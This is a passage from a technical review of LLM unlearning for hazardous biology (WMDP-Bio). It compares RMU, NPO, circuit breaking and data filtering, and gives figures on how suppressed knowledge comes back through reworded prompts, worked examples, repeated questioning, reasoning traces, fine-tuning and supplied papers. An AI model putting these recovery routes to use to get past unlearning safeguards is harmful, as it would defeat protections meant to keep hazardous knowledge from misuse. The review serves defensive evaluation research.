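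The largest increases start from very low scores. The researchers took the RMU version of Zephyr from Li and colleagues, and otherwise chose unlearned models that scored below 20%, which is worse than guessing and usually means that answers are missing.

The table shows separately how often models answered WMDP-Bio questions and how accurate their answers were. Each cell gives the result before and after the most effective prompt. The share answered is the score divided by the accuracy on answered questions. The last column recalculates the score with Jang and colleagues' rule, which gives 25% credit for an invalid answer.

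| Model | Reported score, % | Share answered, % | Right among answered, % | Rescored, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5 → 22.0 | 27 → 36 | 68.9 → 60.5 | 36.8 → 37.9 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6 → 27.4 | 37 → 78 | 39.1 → 35.0 | 30.3 → 32.8 |
| Llama, LLMU | 3.0 → 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 59.4 → 48.6 | 26.7 → 43.2 |

Zephyr's RMU score nearly doubled, but the model answered twice as many questions and got a slightly smaller fraction of them right. Under the other scoring rule, its recovery shrinks from almost 13 points to 2.5. Llama's LLMU score still rises by 16 points, which probably includes some real recall, though a model could reach 43% just by picking long options.

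Even with unchanged prompts, LLMU seems to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. The LLMU version of Zephyr answered only about a quarter of the questions, but it got 69% of those right, slightly more than the original model scored on the full set. The questions it answered may have been easier than average, but a model that had lost its knowledge of the subject would not do that well on any large group of questions.

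No prompt worked on the RMU version of Llama. Doshi and Stickland treated accuracy below 35% among answered questions as too close to chance to count, and none of the prompts they tried reached that level.

The two studies therefore agree about RMU more than their headlines suggest. Both find that the RMU model often fails to answer with a letter, and neither recovers much hazardous biology by prompting. They agree about format partly because both tested the same published version of Zephyr. Only Jang and colleagues tested ELM, only Doshi and Stickland tested LLMU, and the two studies scored missing answers differently. Jang and colleagues suggest that formatting explains many of the successes reported in earlier work, and the figures above support this for RMU on WMDP-Bio.

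Formatting doesn't explain all of the recovery. In a separate experiment, Doshi and Stickland tried to make the models forget biology in general, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set. Giving the RMU version of Llama five solved questions from an unrelated subject then raised its score from 13.6% to 37.6%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from 34% to 42%. The LLMU version went from 57% to 64%, compared with 70% for the original model. The examples seem to have restored some knowledge as well as getting the models to answer with a letter more often. A broad subject may be harder to suppress evenly than a narrow one.

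### Why a failed prompt is not erasure

The RMU version of Llama is also the best example of why a null result can be weak evidence that knowledge is gone. After every prompt failed, Doshi and Stickland trained the model further on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. Its WMDP-Bio score returned to 72.0%, against 71.0% before unlearning. The other three unlearned models also returned to within a point or two of their original scores. The training ran for 1,000 steps, but 100 were enough in most cases.

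Such brief training on general web text can't plausibly have taught a model expert virology from scratch, so the knowledge was still there when the prompts failed. Doshi and Stickland conclude that RMU and LLMU both teach a model a filter that keeps it from answering. For RMU, that explanation fits the evidence better than the "robust knowledge removal" that Jang and colleagues describe.

Later work supports the general point but differs on whether unrelated text is enough to recover the knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studies methods related to RMU and reports that changing the weights, by further training or by deleting some of them, often brings accuracy close to the base model's. A small number of samples from the forget set, or from related biology, was enough for a full recovery, but unrelated text was not. The unrelated text was Wikitext, which RMU normally uses as its retain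 set. This might account for the difference, because a model that has just been trained to behave normally on Wikitext has little left to correct when trained on more of it.

Outsiders usually can't retrain a closed model, so resistance to prompting is worth something there even if the knowledge is still in the weights.

### Resistance that may be damage

A method can also resist prompting by damaging the model's general abilities. RepNoise had the lowest WMDP-Bio scores of the eight methods in the table, and none of the rewordings changed them much. But it scored only 37% on tinyMMLU, compared with 58% for ELM.

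Jang and colleagues credit only RMU, PB&J and RR with resisting prompts while keeping general ability, but that division isn't very firm. On Llama, RMU scores 53% on tinyMMLU and the version with latent adversarial training scores 50%. The exam has only 100 questions, so a three-point difference could easily be chance.

General exams also largely miss damage close to the hazardous topics, as Diamant and colleagues found. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared how unlearned models handle the forget set, safe text from the same field, and Wikitext. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next word. On Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, RMU multiplied perplexity by about 10,000 on the forget set and by about 100 on the safe same-field text, and left it unchanged on Wikitext. Unlearning also changed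 how sensitive the model's predictions were to its weights, by 7.1% for the forget set, 6.0% for the safe same-field text and 0.2% for Wikitext.

If a model predicts biology that badly, it isn't surprising that rewording a question as a poem or in plainer language doesn't help, because the question is still about biology. The model might also be unable to use a hint that would help a working model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar view from conversations with unlearned models, and suggests that RMU's apparent robustness may reflect "behavioral rigidity" rather than erasure. This is a reason not to read RMU's flat scores as a sign of clean removal, and it means that prompting tests probably understate what the weights still hold.

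### Newer and larger models

Worked examples can have a much larger effect than Jang and colleagues found. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) put five solved questions on hazardous biology before questions about other facts in the same field. They gave the same examples to the model before unlearning, which completes the four-cell design. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

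| Method | No examples | Five examples | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.495 | 0.517 | |
| NPO | 0.139 | 0.511 | 98% |
| UNDIAL | 0.132 | 0.510 | 98% |
| GradDiff | 0.320 | 0.394 | 30% |
| RMU | 0.205 | 0.294 | 23% |
| RepSelect | 0.000 | 0.001 | none |

NPO trains the model to be less likely to produce text from the forget set, and UNDIAL retrains it on its own predictions after lowering those for unwanted text. Models unlearned with either method recovered almost completely when given five examples, while the same examples raised the base model's score by only two points. Because the prompt did not contain the answers, this large gain is strong evidence that the two methods had only suppressed the knowledge. RMU again resisted recovery better than most methods.

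RepSelect is the team's own method. It removes from each training update the directions that hazardous text most shares with ordinary text, so that the changes target what is specific to the forget set. The near-zero score is lower than ignorance would produce. A model that had never learned the material would still choose the right option about a quarter of the time, or give some probability to the ordinary words in the answer. RepSelect may have taught the model to avoid the right answers, or left it unable to write any sensible answer to such questions. A separate retraining test provides better evidence. Ten passes over related hazardous facts raised the average probability of the correct answer only from 0.017 to 0.033, compared with 0.160 for the original model.

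The experiment has only 95 test questions, and the paper describes the score as accuracy in one place and as the probability of the correct answer in another. Results on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, are hard to interpret because it scored only 0.102 without examples before unlearning, and three of the unlearned versions scored higher than that. With ten examples, the original model scored 0.222. Four of the five older unlearning methods matched or slightly beat that score, while RMU reached 0.155 and RepSelect stayed at 0.001.

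Nearly all the models in these prompting experiments have about seven or eight billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-9B is only slightly larger. Work on bigger models has mostly measured things other than recovery through prompting. *Mark, Don't Erase* applied RMU to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-14B. When the model had to answer in its own words, it got 8.4% right, compared with 42.7% for the original, and nearly all its other replies were wrong answers rather than refusals. The open-ended format exposed no hidden knowledge, but it is a harder test than multiple choice and gives the model no help. Ataee and Triantafillou studied models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they examined changes inside the models and did not try to recover knowledge by prompting.

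Larger models could be more or less vulnerable to prompting than small ones. They make better use of worked examples and handle odd phrasing better, so prompting might recover more of the unlearned knowledge. But they may also detect a hazardous topic in any wording, which would make an unlearning method that responds to the topic harder to get around. The results for small models don't show which effect is stronger, and they are weak evidence that a method which resists rewording at eight billion parameters would also resist it in a much larger model.

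## Step-by-step reasoning and repeated questioning

Most of the prompts in the previous section asked for an answer straight away. A model can also reason in writing first, and everything it writes becomes part of its input for the next word. This could raise an unlearned model's WMDP-Bio score in three ways.

The model may reach a suppressed fact indirectly. If unlearning blocks the year the WHO was founded only in response to direct questions, a model that begins by writing about the history of public health might produce "1948" and then copy it into its answer. It may also deduce the fact from others it kept, such as the age of the United Nations. On a question with four options, it may be able to rule out two wrong ones, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%. A model that could do this on half of the questions would score 37.5% without knowing any of the answers.

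If a model can still reach an unlearned fact by another path, the unlearning method failed to remove it. Deducing the fact from retained knowledge suggests instead that the developer chose too little to remove. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, a deducible fact isn't erased, because the retained facts still carry information about it. But a better unlearning method wouldn't prevent the deduction unless the developer also removed some of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

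### Deducing a deleted fact

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with an invented family. A developer makes a model forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The model still knows that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that Xavier is Wyatt's father, and anybody who has both facts can work out the deleted one. (Wyatt could be a stepson, but a multiple-choice test rewards good bets.)

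Let *K* be everything the model knew, *U* the facts that unlearning removed, and *R* a set of rules such as "a husband's child is also the wife's child". Write Ω for everything that follows from a set of facts under the rules. The method has "deeply" unlearned a fact *k* if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

In the example, the developer has to delete not only the target fact but also the fact about either the marriage or the fatherhood.

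The team tested four unlearning methods on four models, the largest of them Llama-3-8B, using 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 made-up people. The methods easily removed a target fact, but they either left enough other facts to deduce it or also destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. The larger models did better. The team asked the models about each fact separately and applied the rules of deduction outside the model, so the experiment measures what a person could deduce from a model's answers and doesn't show that the model would make the deduction itself.

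*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) comes closer to that by using questions that take several steps to answer. It reports that unlearned facts leak through alternative chains of reasoning, and that multi-step questions sometimes recover them more easily than direct ones.

One response is to delete the supporting facts too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, search a model for chains of facts that lead to the target. They then choose the set of facts that breaks every chain and has the lowest total confidence from the model. If a model's confidence were 90% for the marriage in the Ross family and 60% for the fatherhood, the method would delete the fatherhood. They tested the method on Harry Potter facts in two models of about 30 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The models could still infer the target when only the target was deleted. Deleting the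 chosen supporting facts as well gave deeper forgetting, and did less damage than deleting every supporting fact. The method can only break the chains that its search finds.

If deduction were the main cause of leaks, the facts with the most links to other knowledge should leak most. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested this in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, using facts about Harry Potter and US senators in four models. Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After one unlearning method, the correlation was weaker but still positive (0.16 to 0.33). After gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly, the correlation was negative (−0.14 to −0.25), so well-connected facts leaked slightly less than the others. Links to other knowledge don't reliably make a fact harder to remove, and these correlations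 are too weak to be much use for predicting whether a particular fact will leak.

None of these results concerns biology, where deduction is probably harder for developers to prevent. The facts that support a WMDP-Bio answer may be textbook biology, which the model is supposed to keep. Biological facts are also linked more loosely than relationships in a family tree. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* points out that inferences between real facts are often uncertain or depend on context, so fixed rules miss many of them. A loose link can still be enough to pick the best of four options, and removing all such links might remove a great deal of ordinary biology.

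### Asking the model again

A user who doubts an answer will often just ask again. In March 2026, Pan and Wang tested what this does to unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B on WMDP-Bio. They used gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, and also versions of the first two with extra training to preserve general knowledge. After the model's first answer, they tried three kinds of follow-up:

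- They told the model when its answer was wrong and asked for another.
- They did the same but also removed the wrong option, so that the model had to choose from the other three.
- They asked the model to reconsider, without telling it whether it had been right.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. "Retain training" means ordinary training on text the model should keep.

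| Model | First answer | Told it was wrong | Wrong option removed | Asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base model | 66.9 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0 | 59.2 | 75.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 24.9 | 69.7 | 70.2 | 47.8 |
| Llama, NPO with retain training | 25.4 | 70.9 | 70.9 | 52.8 |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 53.8 | 26.8 |
| Zephyr, base model | 62.8 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 55.3 |
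| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 24.9 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 28.9 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7 | 54.3 | 69.2 | 25.1 |
| Zephyr, NPO with retain training | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 36.6 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1 | 39.8 | 55.8 | 29.2 |

When the testers remove the wrong option and ask again, a model that knows nothing scores 50%, not 25%, so the scores of about 70% are weaker evidence of a complete recovery than they appear. Such a model gets 25% of the questions right on the first try. It then guesses among three options on the other 75% and gets a third of them right, which adds another 25 points. It also scores 50% when the testers only say that the answer was wrong, if it always switches to a different option. The base models, which had no lost knowledge to recover, also gained 16 to 19 points from these two follow-ups.

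A score of 70% is therefore 20 points above the 50% expected from guessing, not 45 points above 25%, though this is still a large margin. After gradient ascent, Llama picked the right answer from the remaining three options 67.5% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from cues in the options, such as their length, which would help more with one wrong option removed.

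Pan and Wang suggest that the follow-up triggers extra reasoning, which bypasses a shallow suppression of the knowledge. An alternative explanation is that telling the model its answer was wrong helps it guess. Guessing accounts for the rise to 50% in the first two follow-ups, but it can't explain any gain when the testers only ask the model to reconsider, because that request contains no information about the answer.

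The Llama results are clear evidence against pure guessing. When asked to reconsider, the version unlearned with gradient ascent changed 17.8% of its answers, and its accuracy rose by 16.5 points. So at least 93% of the changes were from wrong to right, whereas a model switching at random from a wrong answer would pick the right one a third of the time. For the two NPO versions in the table, at least 84% of the changes were corrections. The evidence from Zephyr is much weaker. Asking it to reconsider added four points or less after gradient ascent or plain NPO, and 11 points after NPO with retain training.

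But it is also hard to attribute the result to reasoning. The testers instructed the models to answer with only one letter, then took whichever letter had the highest score. No model wrote out any reasoning, so the experiment did not test chain of thought.

A simpler explanation is that some of these models chose the same letter for almost every question. Llama after NPO and Zephyr after gradient ascent both scored exactly 24.90% on their first answers, which would be an odd coincidence unless both nearly always chose the same letter. A follow-up could then make the model switch letters and reveal a ranking of the other options that unlearning had barely changed. Scores on MMLU, a general exam, fit this explanation. The versions unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO scored between 23% and 30%, against 55% to 57% for the base models. These methods had apparently broken the models' ability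 to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, while leaving much of the biology in the weights.

RMU held up under all three follow-ups. With the wrong option removed, the two RMU versions chose correctly from the remaining three 36.8% and 34.9% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Asking them to reconsider didn't help.

Pan and Wang also put a five-question conversation before the test question, with the correct answer supplied after each mistake. This raised the WMDP-Bio scores of most of the gradient ascent and NPO models, by up to about 10 points. But after five biology questions from WMDP, the MMLU score of the Llama RMU model fell from 55% to 23%, and that of the Zephyr RMU model fell from 54% to 25%. Five questions from an unrelated subject caused no such drop. Biology earlier in the conversation seems to disrupt how an RMU model processes later text. If so, an RMU model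 that reasons about biology in writing may disrupt its own processing, because its words become part of its input.

### Clean answers beside leaking reasoning

Developers train reasoning models to write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before every answer. Most unlearning methods predate these models. A developer who checks only the final answers could miss hazardous knowledge in the traces.

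In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to two open-weight DeepSeek reasoning models, built on Llama-8B and Qwen-14B, using biology papers as the forget set. The team calls its test "WMDP", but it was probably WMDP-Bio, because nearly all of the reported percentages match whole numbers of questions out of WMDP-Bio's 1,273. OpenAI's o3-mini judged each reasoning trace and counted it as leaking if it supported the correct answer, ruled out a wrong option, or added knowledge relevant to the question.

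| Model | Final answers correct, % | Traces that leak, % | Average on maths and science tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base model | 61.8 | 72.5 | 52.7 |
| Llama-8B, RMU | 30.7 | 19.7 | 49.5 |
| Llama-8B, R²MU | 30.9 | 1.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen-14B, base model | 75.7 | 86.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen-14B, RMU | 30.6 | 31.2 | 48.9 |
| Qwen-14B, R²MU | 30.7 | 0.0 | 63.0 |

After RMU, the final answers appear free of the unlearned knowledge, but between a fifth and a third of the reasoning traces still reveal it. In the published examples, the RMU model reaches the correct option in its trace, then gives a different letter as its final answer. A user of an open-weight model can read the trace and ignore the final answer.

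However, these figures have no chance baseline. The correct answer is among the four options the model sees, so a trace that supported a randomly chosen option would count as leaking a quarter of the time. Ruling out a wrong option by luck is even easier, since three of the four are wrong. The 19.7% for Llama could therefore come entirely from lucky guesses, and even the 31.2% for Qwen is weak evidence of surviving knowledge. Running the same judge on traces from a model that had never seen the biology would show how often lucky guesses count as leaks.

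*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, by Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), raises a different objection. They taught another DeepSeek reasoning model about 60 fictional authors, including a distinctive made-up phrase for each. They then used NPO to make it forget the phrases, but applied it only to the final answers. When they prompted the unlearned model with the first few words of each phrase, the complete phrase appeared in 83% of the reasoning traces and 60% of the answers.

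That 23-point gap is not a reliable measure of hidden memory. When Li, Fan and Zhuang replaced the model's reasoning trace with a short neutral sentence, without changing the weights, the share of correct answers fell from 60% to 37%. When they repeated the experiment from a different random start, the same replacement raised the share from 68% to 100%. On a second model, which often left out the marker that ends the reasoning, the gap was either −92 or +92 points, depending on how the scoring program handled the missing marker.

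They are right that the size of the gap is weak evidence of what the weights contain. Even if the trace is only repeating a template from training, as they suggest it may be, the fact could still be in the weights. The prompt contained only the beginning of each invented phrase, so the model must have got the rest from its weights. This makes the fictional authors a better test than WMDP-Bio, where every prompt includes the right answer.

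### The missing control for chain of thought

No published study appears to isolate the effect of chain of thought on unlearned biological knowledge, using the base model as a control. Such a study would need the four-cell design, with written reasoning in place of tools, and ideally a filtered model as well.

In the experiment by Wang, Fan and colleagues, the RMU models finished 31 and 45 points below their base models even with full reasoning, so chain of thought didn't close the gap. When the team tried to switch the reasoning off by giving the models an empty reasoning section to start from, the RMU models' final scores changed by about a tenth of a point. But the models often reasoned anyway, and the team didn't report the same test for the base models, so we can't tell how much reasoning normally adds on these questions.

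The low scores may also partly reflect damage to reasoning ability. RMU cut the Qwen model's average on maths and science tests from 66% to 49%, and a model that reasons badly will deduce less from the knowledge it retains. The evidence so far suggests that reasoning alone recovers little after RMU, at least in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on biology for gradient ascent or NPO, although the follow-up questions showed that a good deal of knowledge survives both methods.

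### Unlearning methods for reasoning models

The R²MU rows in the table are for Wang, Fan and colleagues' own method, which extends RMU to the model's reasoning traces. They split each forget paper into pieces, had the model write a reasoning trace about each piece, and trained it to scramble its activations on both the traces and the papers. The loss for the traces has the same form as RMU's forget term.

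They also added a retain term for worked solutions to maths problems, which keeps the model's activations on ordinary reasoning close to their original values. Without that term, the Llama model scored zero on all three maths and science tests. With it, both models kept nearly all their reasoning ability, and almost none of their reasoning traces on hazardous biology leaked.

Those traces are clean because they are gibberish. In the printed examples, the R²MU model produces strings of "wait" and "no" with hardly a complete thought. This protects against a user who reads the trace, but RMU causes the same kind of disruption, so the gibberish gives no more reason than RMU's output does to think the knowledge has left the weights. The team didn't test whether adversarial prompts or further training would bring it back.

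Switching off the reasoning is not a reliable alternative. An attempt with RMU failed, and Li, Fan and Zhuang cite earlier work on R-TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, showing that suppressing the reasoning trace can make a model more likely to give the forgotten answer.

Newer methods also aim to remove forgotten information from the reasoning trace. *REDaCT* (2026) defines success as removing the forget set's influence from both the trace and the answer. *CiPO* (2026) has a language model rate each trace from 0 to 1 by how much of the forgotten answer it retains, reconstructs or hints at. A graded score can pick up partial leaks, but because the judge is given the answer, it may detect hints that a user wouldn't.

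Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning through Reasoning*, make reasoning part of unlearning. They train a model on examples of reasoning about whether a question falls within the forbidden subject, followed by a refusal, and add gradient ascent to remove the underlying knowledge. They report better forgetting and better retention on WMDP than earlier methods. They want the model to recognise a forbidden question in any wording, and they show that an NPO model without this training answered a question in English with nonsense but revealed the same knowledge when asked in Spanish.

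A model that recognises a forbidden subject and declines behaves much like one with ordinary refusal training, so whether the method counts as unlearning depends on the gradient ascent. Pan and Wang's results give reason for caution, because their gradient ascent models scored 25% on the first try but still had much of the biological knowledge. Liao and colleagues also say their training traces contain the knowledge to be removed, so it is important to check what the model writes before it declines.

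## Scientific text placed in front of the model

None of the prompts in the last two sections stated the answer to the test question, except as one of four options. A user can also paste in a scientific paper that states the answer. If an unlearned model then answers correctly, it may have taken the answer from the paper.

The earlier argument about prompts was that a model's reply can't contain more information about the correct answer *Y* than its inputs do. With a document *D* in the prompt, the inputs include the document as well as the unlearned weights *U*(θ):

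$$I(\text{reply};\,Y) \le I(U(\theta), D;\,Y)$$

The document may contain all the information about *Y* that is missing from the weights, so erasing a fact from the weights does not limit what a model can answer once somebody supplies the right text.

### How a model uses a document

In a typical retrieval system, software cuts a collection of documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A small model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, picks the passages with the most similar lists and places them in the language model's input, ahead of the question. The language model's weights don't change, and the model can't use the passages in a later conversation unless the software supplies them again.

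Suppose a fictional lighthouse at Marrowby was first lit in 1871, and a model was not trained on this fact. The model can only guess the year if asked. But if its input includes a page of local history, it can match "Marrowby lighthouse" in the question to the same words on the page and copy the year beside them. Models learn this skill from almost all of their training text, because predicting the next word of a novel or news report often depends on a detail from several paragraphs earlier. Removing the documents on one subject from the training data therefore leaves the skill largely intact.

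Unlearning methods also try to preserve it, since a model that couldn't use the text in its input would be useless for most purposes.

### The argument that unlearning can't be enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, turned this into a general objection to unlearning as a way of stopping a model from doing something harmful. (They set aside its original purpose, which was to let people withdraw their personal data.)

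Their example uses six features: ears, eyes, a tail, large size, stripes and galloping. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from the model. The model still has every feature that defines a tiger, because it needs them for cats and zebras. If a user explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again.

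Write *M* for the original model, *M̂* for the unlearned one and *X̂* for the removed material. The claim is that some prompt exists for which

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

so the unlearned model, given that prompt, behaves as the original did. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning", and they apply the word to knowledge the model never learned as well as to knowledge it lost.

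The argument applies even to perfect unlearning, where nobody can distinguish the result from a model that never trained on the material. A model that never trained on tigers can still use a definition of a tiger that it is given, so neither a better unlearning algorithm nor filtering the training data would help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter what users send and what the model replies. They accept that these filters have limits too, since the harm in a request can depend on its context.

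This is a position paper without experiments. It argues soundly that a model lacking certain knowledge may still be able to do tasks that depend on it. How much this matters in practice depends on how much the prompt has to supply. The formula doesn't distinguish between a one-sentence definition and a thousand pages of research papers, though only the definition is easy to provide. The tiger is also a favourable example, because it can be described entirely by features the model still knows. Many scientific facts are results of particular experiments, so the user can't supply them with a definition and needs the paper that reports them or someone who has read it.

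Shumailov and colleagues also consider teaching a model that certain subjects are off limits. They object that the developer would have to foresee every harmful use, that users can split a request into harmless-looking pieces, and that a malicious user may learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. They would like a limit on reasoning about a subject that holds no matter how the subject enters the prompt.

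### Two filters and a circuit breaker

O'Brien and colleagues could test part of this argument because their filtered models had never learned most of the relevant biology. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, included more scientific papers and more questions with answers. The team kept other training settings the same, so differences between the filtered and unfiltered models should come from the data.

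The first stage of filtering uses a list of 6,178 technical terms and flags any document that contains at least two of them. A language model extracted candidate terms from the WMDP forget papers, and the team kept those that appeared often enough in these papers relative to general biology papers. In the optional second stage, a small text classifier clears the flagged documents that it classifies as harmless.

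The strong filter used only the list, and removed 8.42% of the documents from the first part of training and 9.36% from annealing. The weak filter differed only during annealing, where it added the classifier and removed 4.96%. To keep the amount of training equal, the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text twice. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that Jang and colleagues tested under the name Representation Rerouting. Like RMU, it disrupts the activations for hazardous text, but instead of pushing them towards one arbitrary point, it turns them at right angles to what they would have been. The usual forget term is

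$$L_{\text{forget}} = \text{average over forget tokens } t \text{ of } \max\left(0,\ \frac{h_{\text{new}}(t)\cdot h_{\text{frozen}}(t)}{\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t)\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the new and the original activations. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a token's activations were originally (1, −2), doubling them to (2, −4) would leave the cosine at 1 and so would not reduce the term. Changing them to (4, 2) would make the dot product 1 × 4 + (−2) × 2 = 0, so the term would fall to zero. The purpose is to erase any information later layers could have read from the original direction. As in RMU, a retain term keeps activations on harmless text close to normal.

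The team applied this at six of the model's 32 layers. They also tried a version with latent adversarial training (LAT), in which an algorithm distorts the model's activations to draw out the unwanted answers and the model learns to resist.

### Scores without documents

*deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the release page for the research group EleutherAI's unfiltered model, lists closed-book scores (with no document in the prompt) for all of these models. The multiple-choice column uses the 868 cleaned WMDP-Bio questions, and the fill-in column uses cloze scoring. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

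| Model | Multiple choice, % | Fill-in, % | General ability, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 54.1 |
| Circuit breaking with LAT | 27.4 | 24.4 | 56.4 |
| Weak filter and circuit breaking | 25.5 | 26.8 | 56.5 |
| Weak filter and circuit breaking with LAT | 30.0 | 23.9 | 58.0 |
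| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.0 | 26.1 | 52.6 |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking with LAT | 27.8 | 24.0 | 56.6 |

The filtered models do no better than guessing on the fill-in test, but they score 9 or 10 points above chance on multiple choice. Circuit breaking gives lower multiple-choice scores, perhaps because it interferes with the model's processing of biology, while a filtered model can still process the biology in the options and use any clues that the cleaning missed. Circuit breaking alone leaves the fill-in score about three standard errors above 25%, so some knowledge probably remains accessible.

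Adding a filter to circuit breaking with LAT barely changes these scores, but filtering holds up better when somebody changes the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores where they were.

The team also put 16 solved questions from outside the test before each test question. They plotted the results but didn't give exact scores. The filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above the circuit-breaking models, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resistant to the examples. Filtering was most effective on the fill-in test. That makes sense if the examples mainly teach a model how to handle multiple-choice options, since they can't supply facts it never learned.

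When the team instead used an algorithm to search for text that would draw out correct answers, the filtered models resisted better on average than the circuit-breaking ones. Such a search can get around suppression, but a filtered model should have little knowledge to draw out.

Examples in a prompt can have much more effect when the model has lost a behaviour rather than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another group, one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. When the prompt included examples of harmful compliance, the filtered model scored 0.85 for complying with harmful requests and the unfiltered model scored 0.67. The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from a few examples. The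 comparison covers only one pair of small models, but the distinction between facts and tendencies fits the biology results.

### The open-book test

To test how well models use text in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a four-option question about each of 1,000 paper abstracts from the WMDP forget set. Experts were supposed to be able to answer the questions from memory, while non-experts would find them hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered them closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt. The score is the share of correct answers.

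The paper charts these results without printed values, but O'Brien and colleagues' description makes the pattern clear. Without the abstract, the filtered model scored close to chance. With it, the model scored much higher, only slightly below the unfiltered model. Filtered models with circuit breaking still had trouble answering correctly, even though the abstract contained the answer.

The filtered model's result is the most useful one for interpreting unlearning experiments. That model had almost none of the relevant knowledge to recall, so nearly all of its gain must have come from the abstract. A similar gain in an unlearned model therefore wouldn't show that the unlearning had failed.

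The experiment also confirms the central prediction of Shumailov and colleagues when a short text contains the answer. It doesn't test the harder case in their tiger example, where the model has to combine a new definition with its existing knowledge.

It is less clear why the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. The team suggests that the best performance combines knowledge in the weights with the text in the prompt. This fits their instructions to Claude, which asked for challenging questions that required deep understanding and solid background knowledge even with the paper open. Those instructions are hard to reconcile with the description of the questions as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. The paper reports no test on people, so we don't know which description is more accurate. If the abstract makes the answers obvious, the model is only doing reading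 that its user could have done, but if the questions require background knowledge, the filtered model has kept enough biology to interpret expert writing.

The same kind of model scored about 34% or 35% on the cleaned WMDP-Bio questions but was near guessing on the closed-book questions here, for which the team had asked Claude to avoid making the correct answer the longest. This is modest evidence that the leftover points on WMDP-Bio come from clues in the answer options.

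### Why circuit breaking hinders reading

Filtering affects what a model can recall, but the model still processes an abstract in its prompt normally. Circuit breaking disrupts the model when it processes text on the targeted subject. The abstract itself triggers this disruption, so it makes little difference whether the answer comes from the weights or the prompt.

Circuit breaking interferes with the strongly filtered model's use of the biology abstracts, but not with its reading of ordinary English. In LAMBADA, one of the four general tests, the model must predict the last word of a passage, a word that people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. The unfiltered model scored 47.1%, the strongly filtered model 47.3%, and the strongly filtered model with circuit breaking 47.6%.

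The chart doesn't show circuit breaking on an unfiltered model, and it combines the versions with and without LAT in one bar. The filtered model used the supplied text well without circuit breaking, so circuit breaking must account for most of the lost accuracy. But an unfiltered model still has the biology in its weights, so it could combine that knowledge with the text and might be harder to disrupt.

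RMU should hinder reading for the same reason. This fits Pan and Wang's finding that a few biology questions ruined an RMU model's later answers on other subjects. But O'Brien and colleagues didn't run the open-book test on RMU, so its effect on reading remains a prediction. The protection isn't permanent either, because no defence they tested held up against further training combined with supplied text.

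### The cost to legitimate biology

A defence that stops a model from reading about hazardous biology may also stop it from reading about vaccines. A researcher who asks a model with circuit breakers to summarise a new virology paper could get a useless answer even with the paper attached, because the paper itself would trigger the disruption. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure this. Measuring it would require an open-book test on harmless papers, including some from fields close to the hazardous ones.

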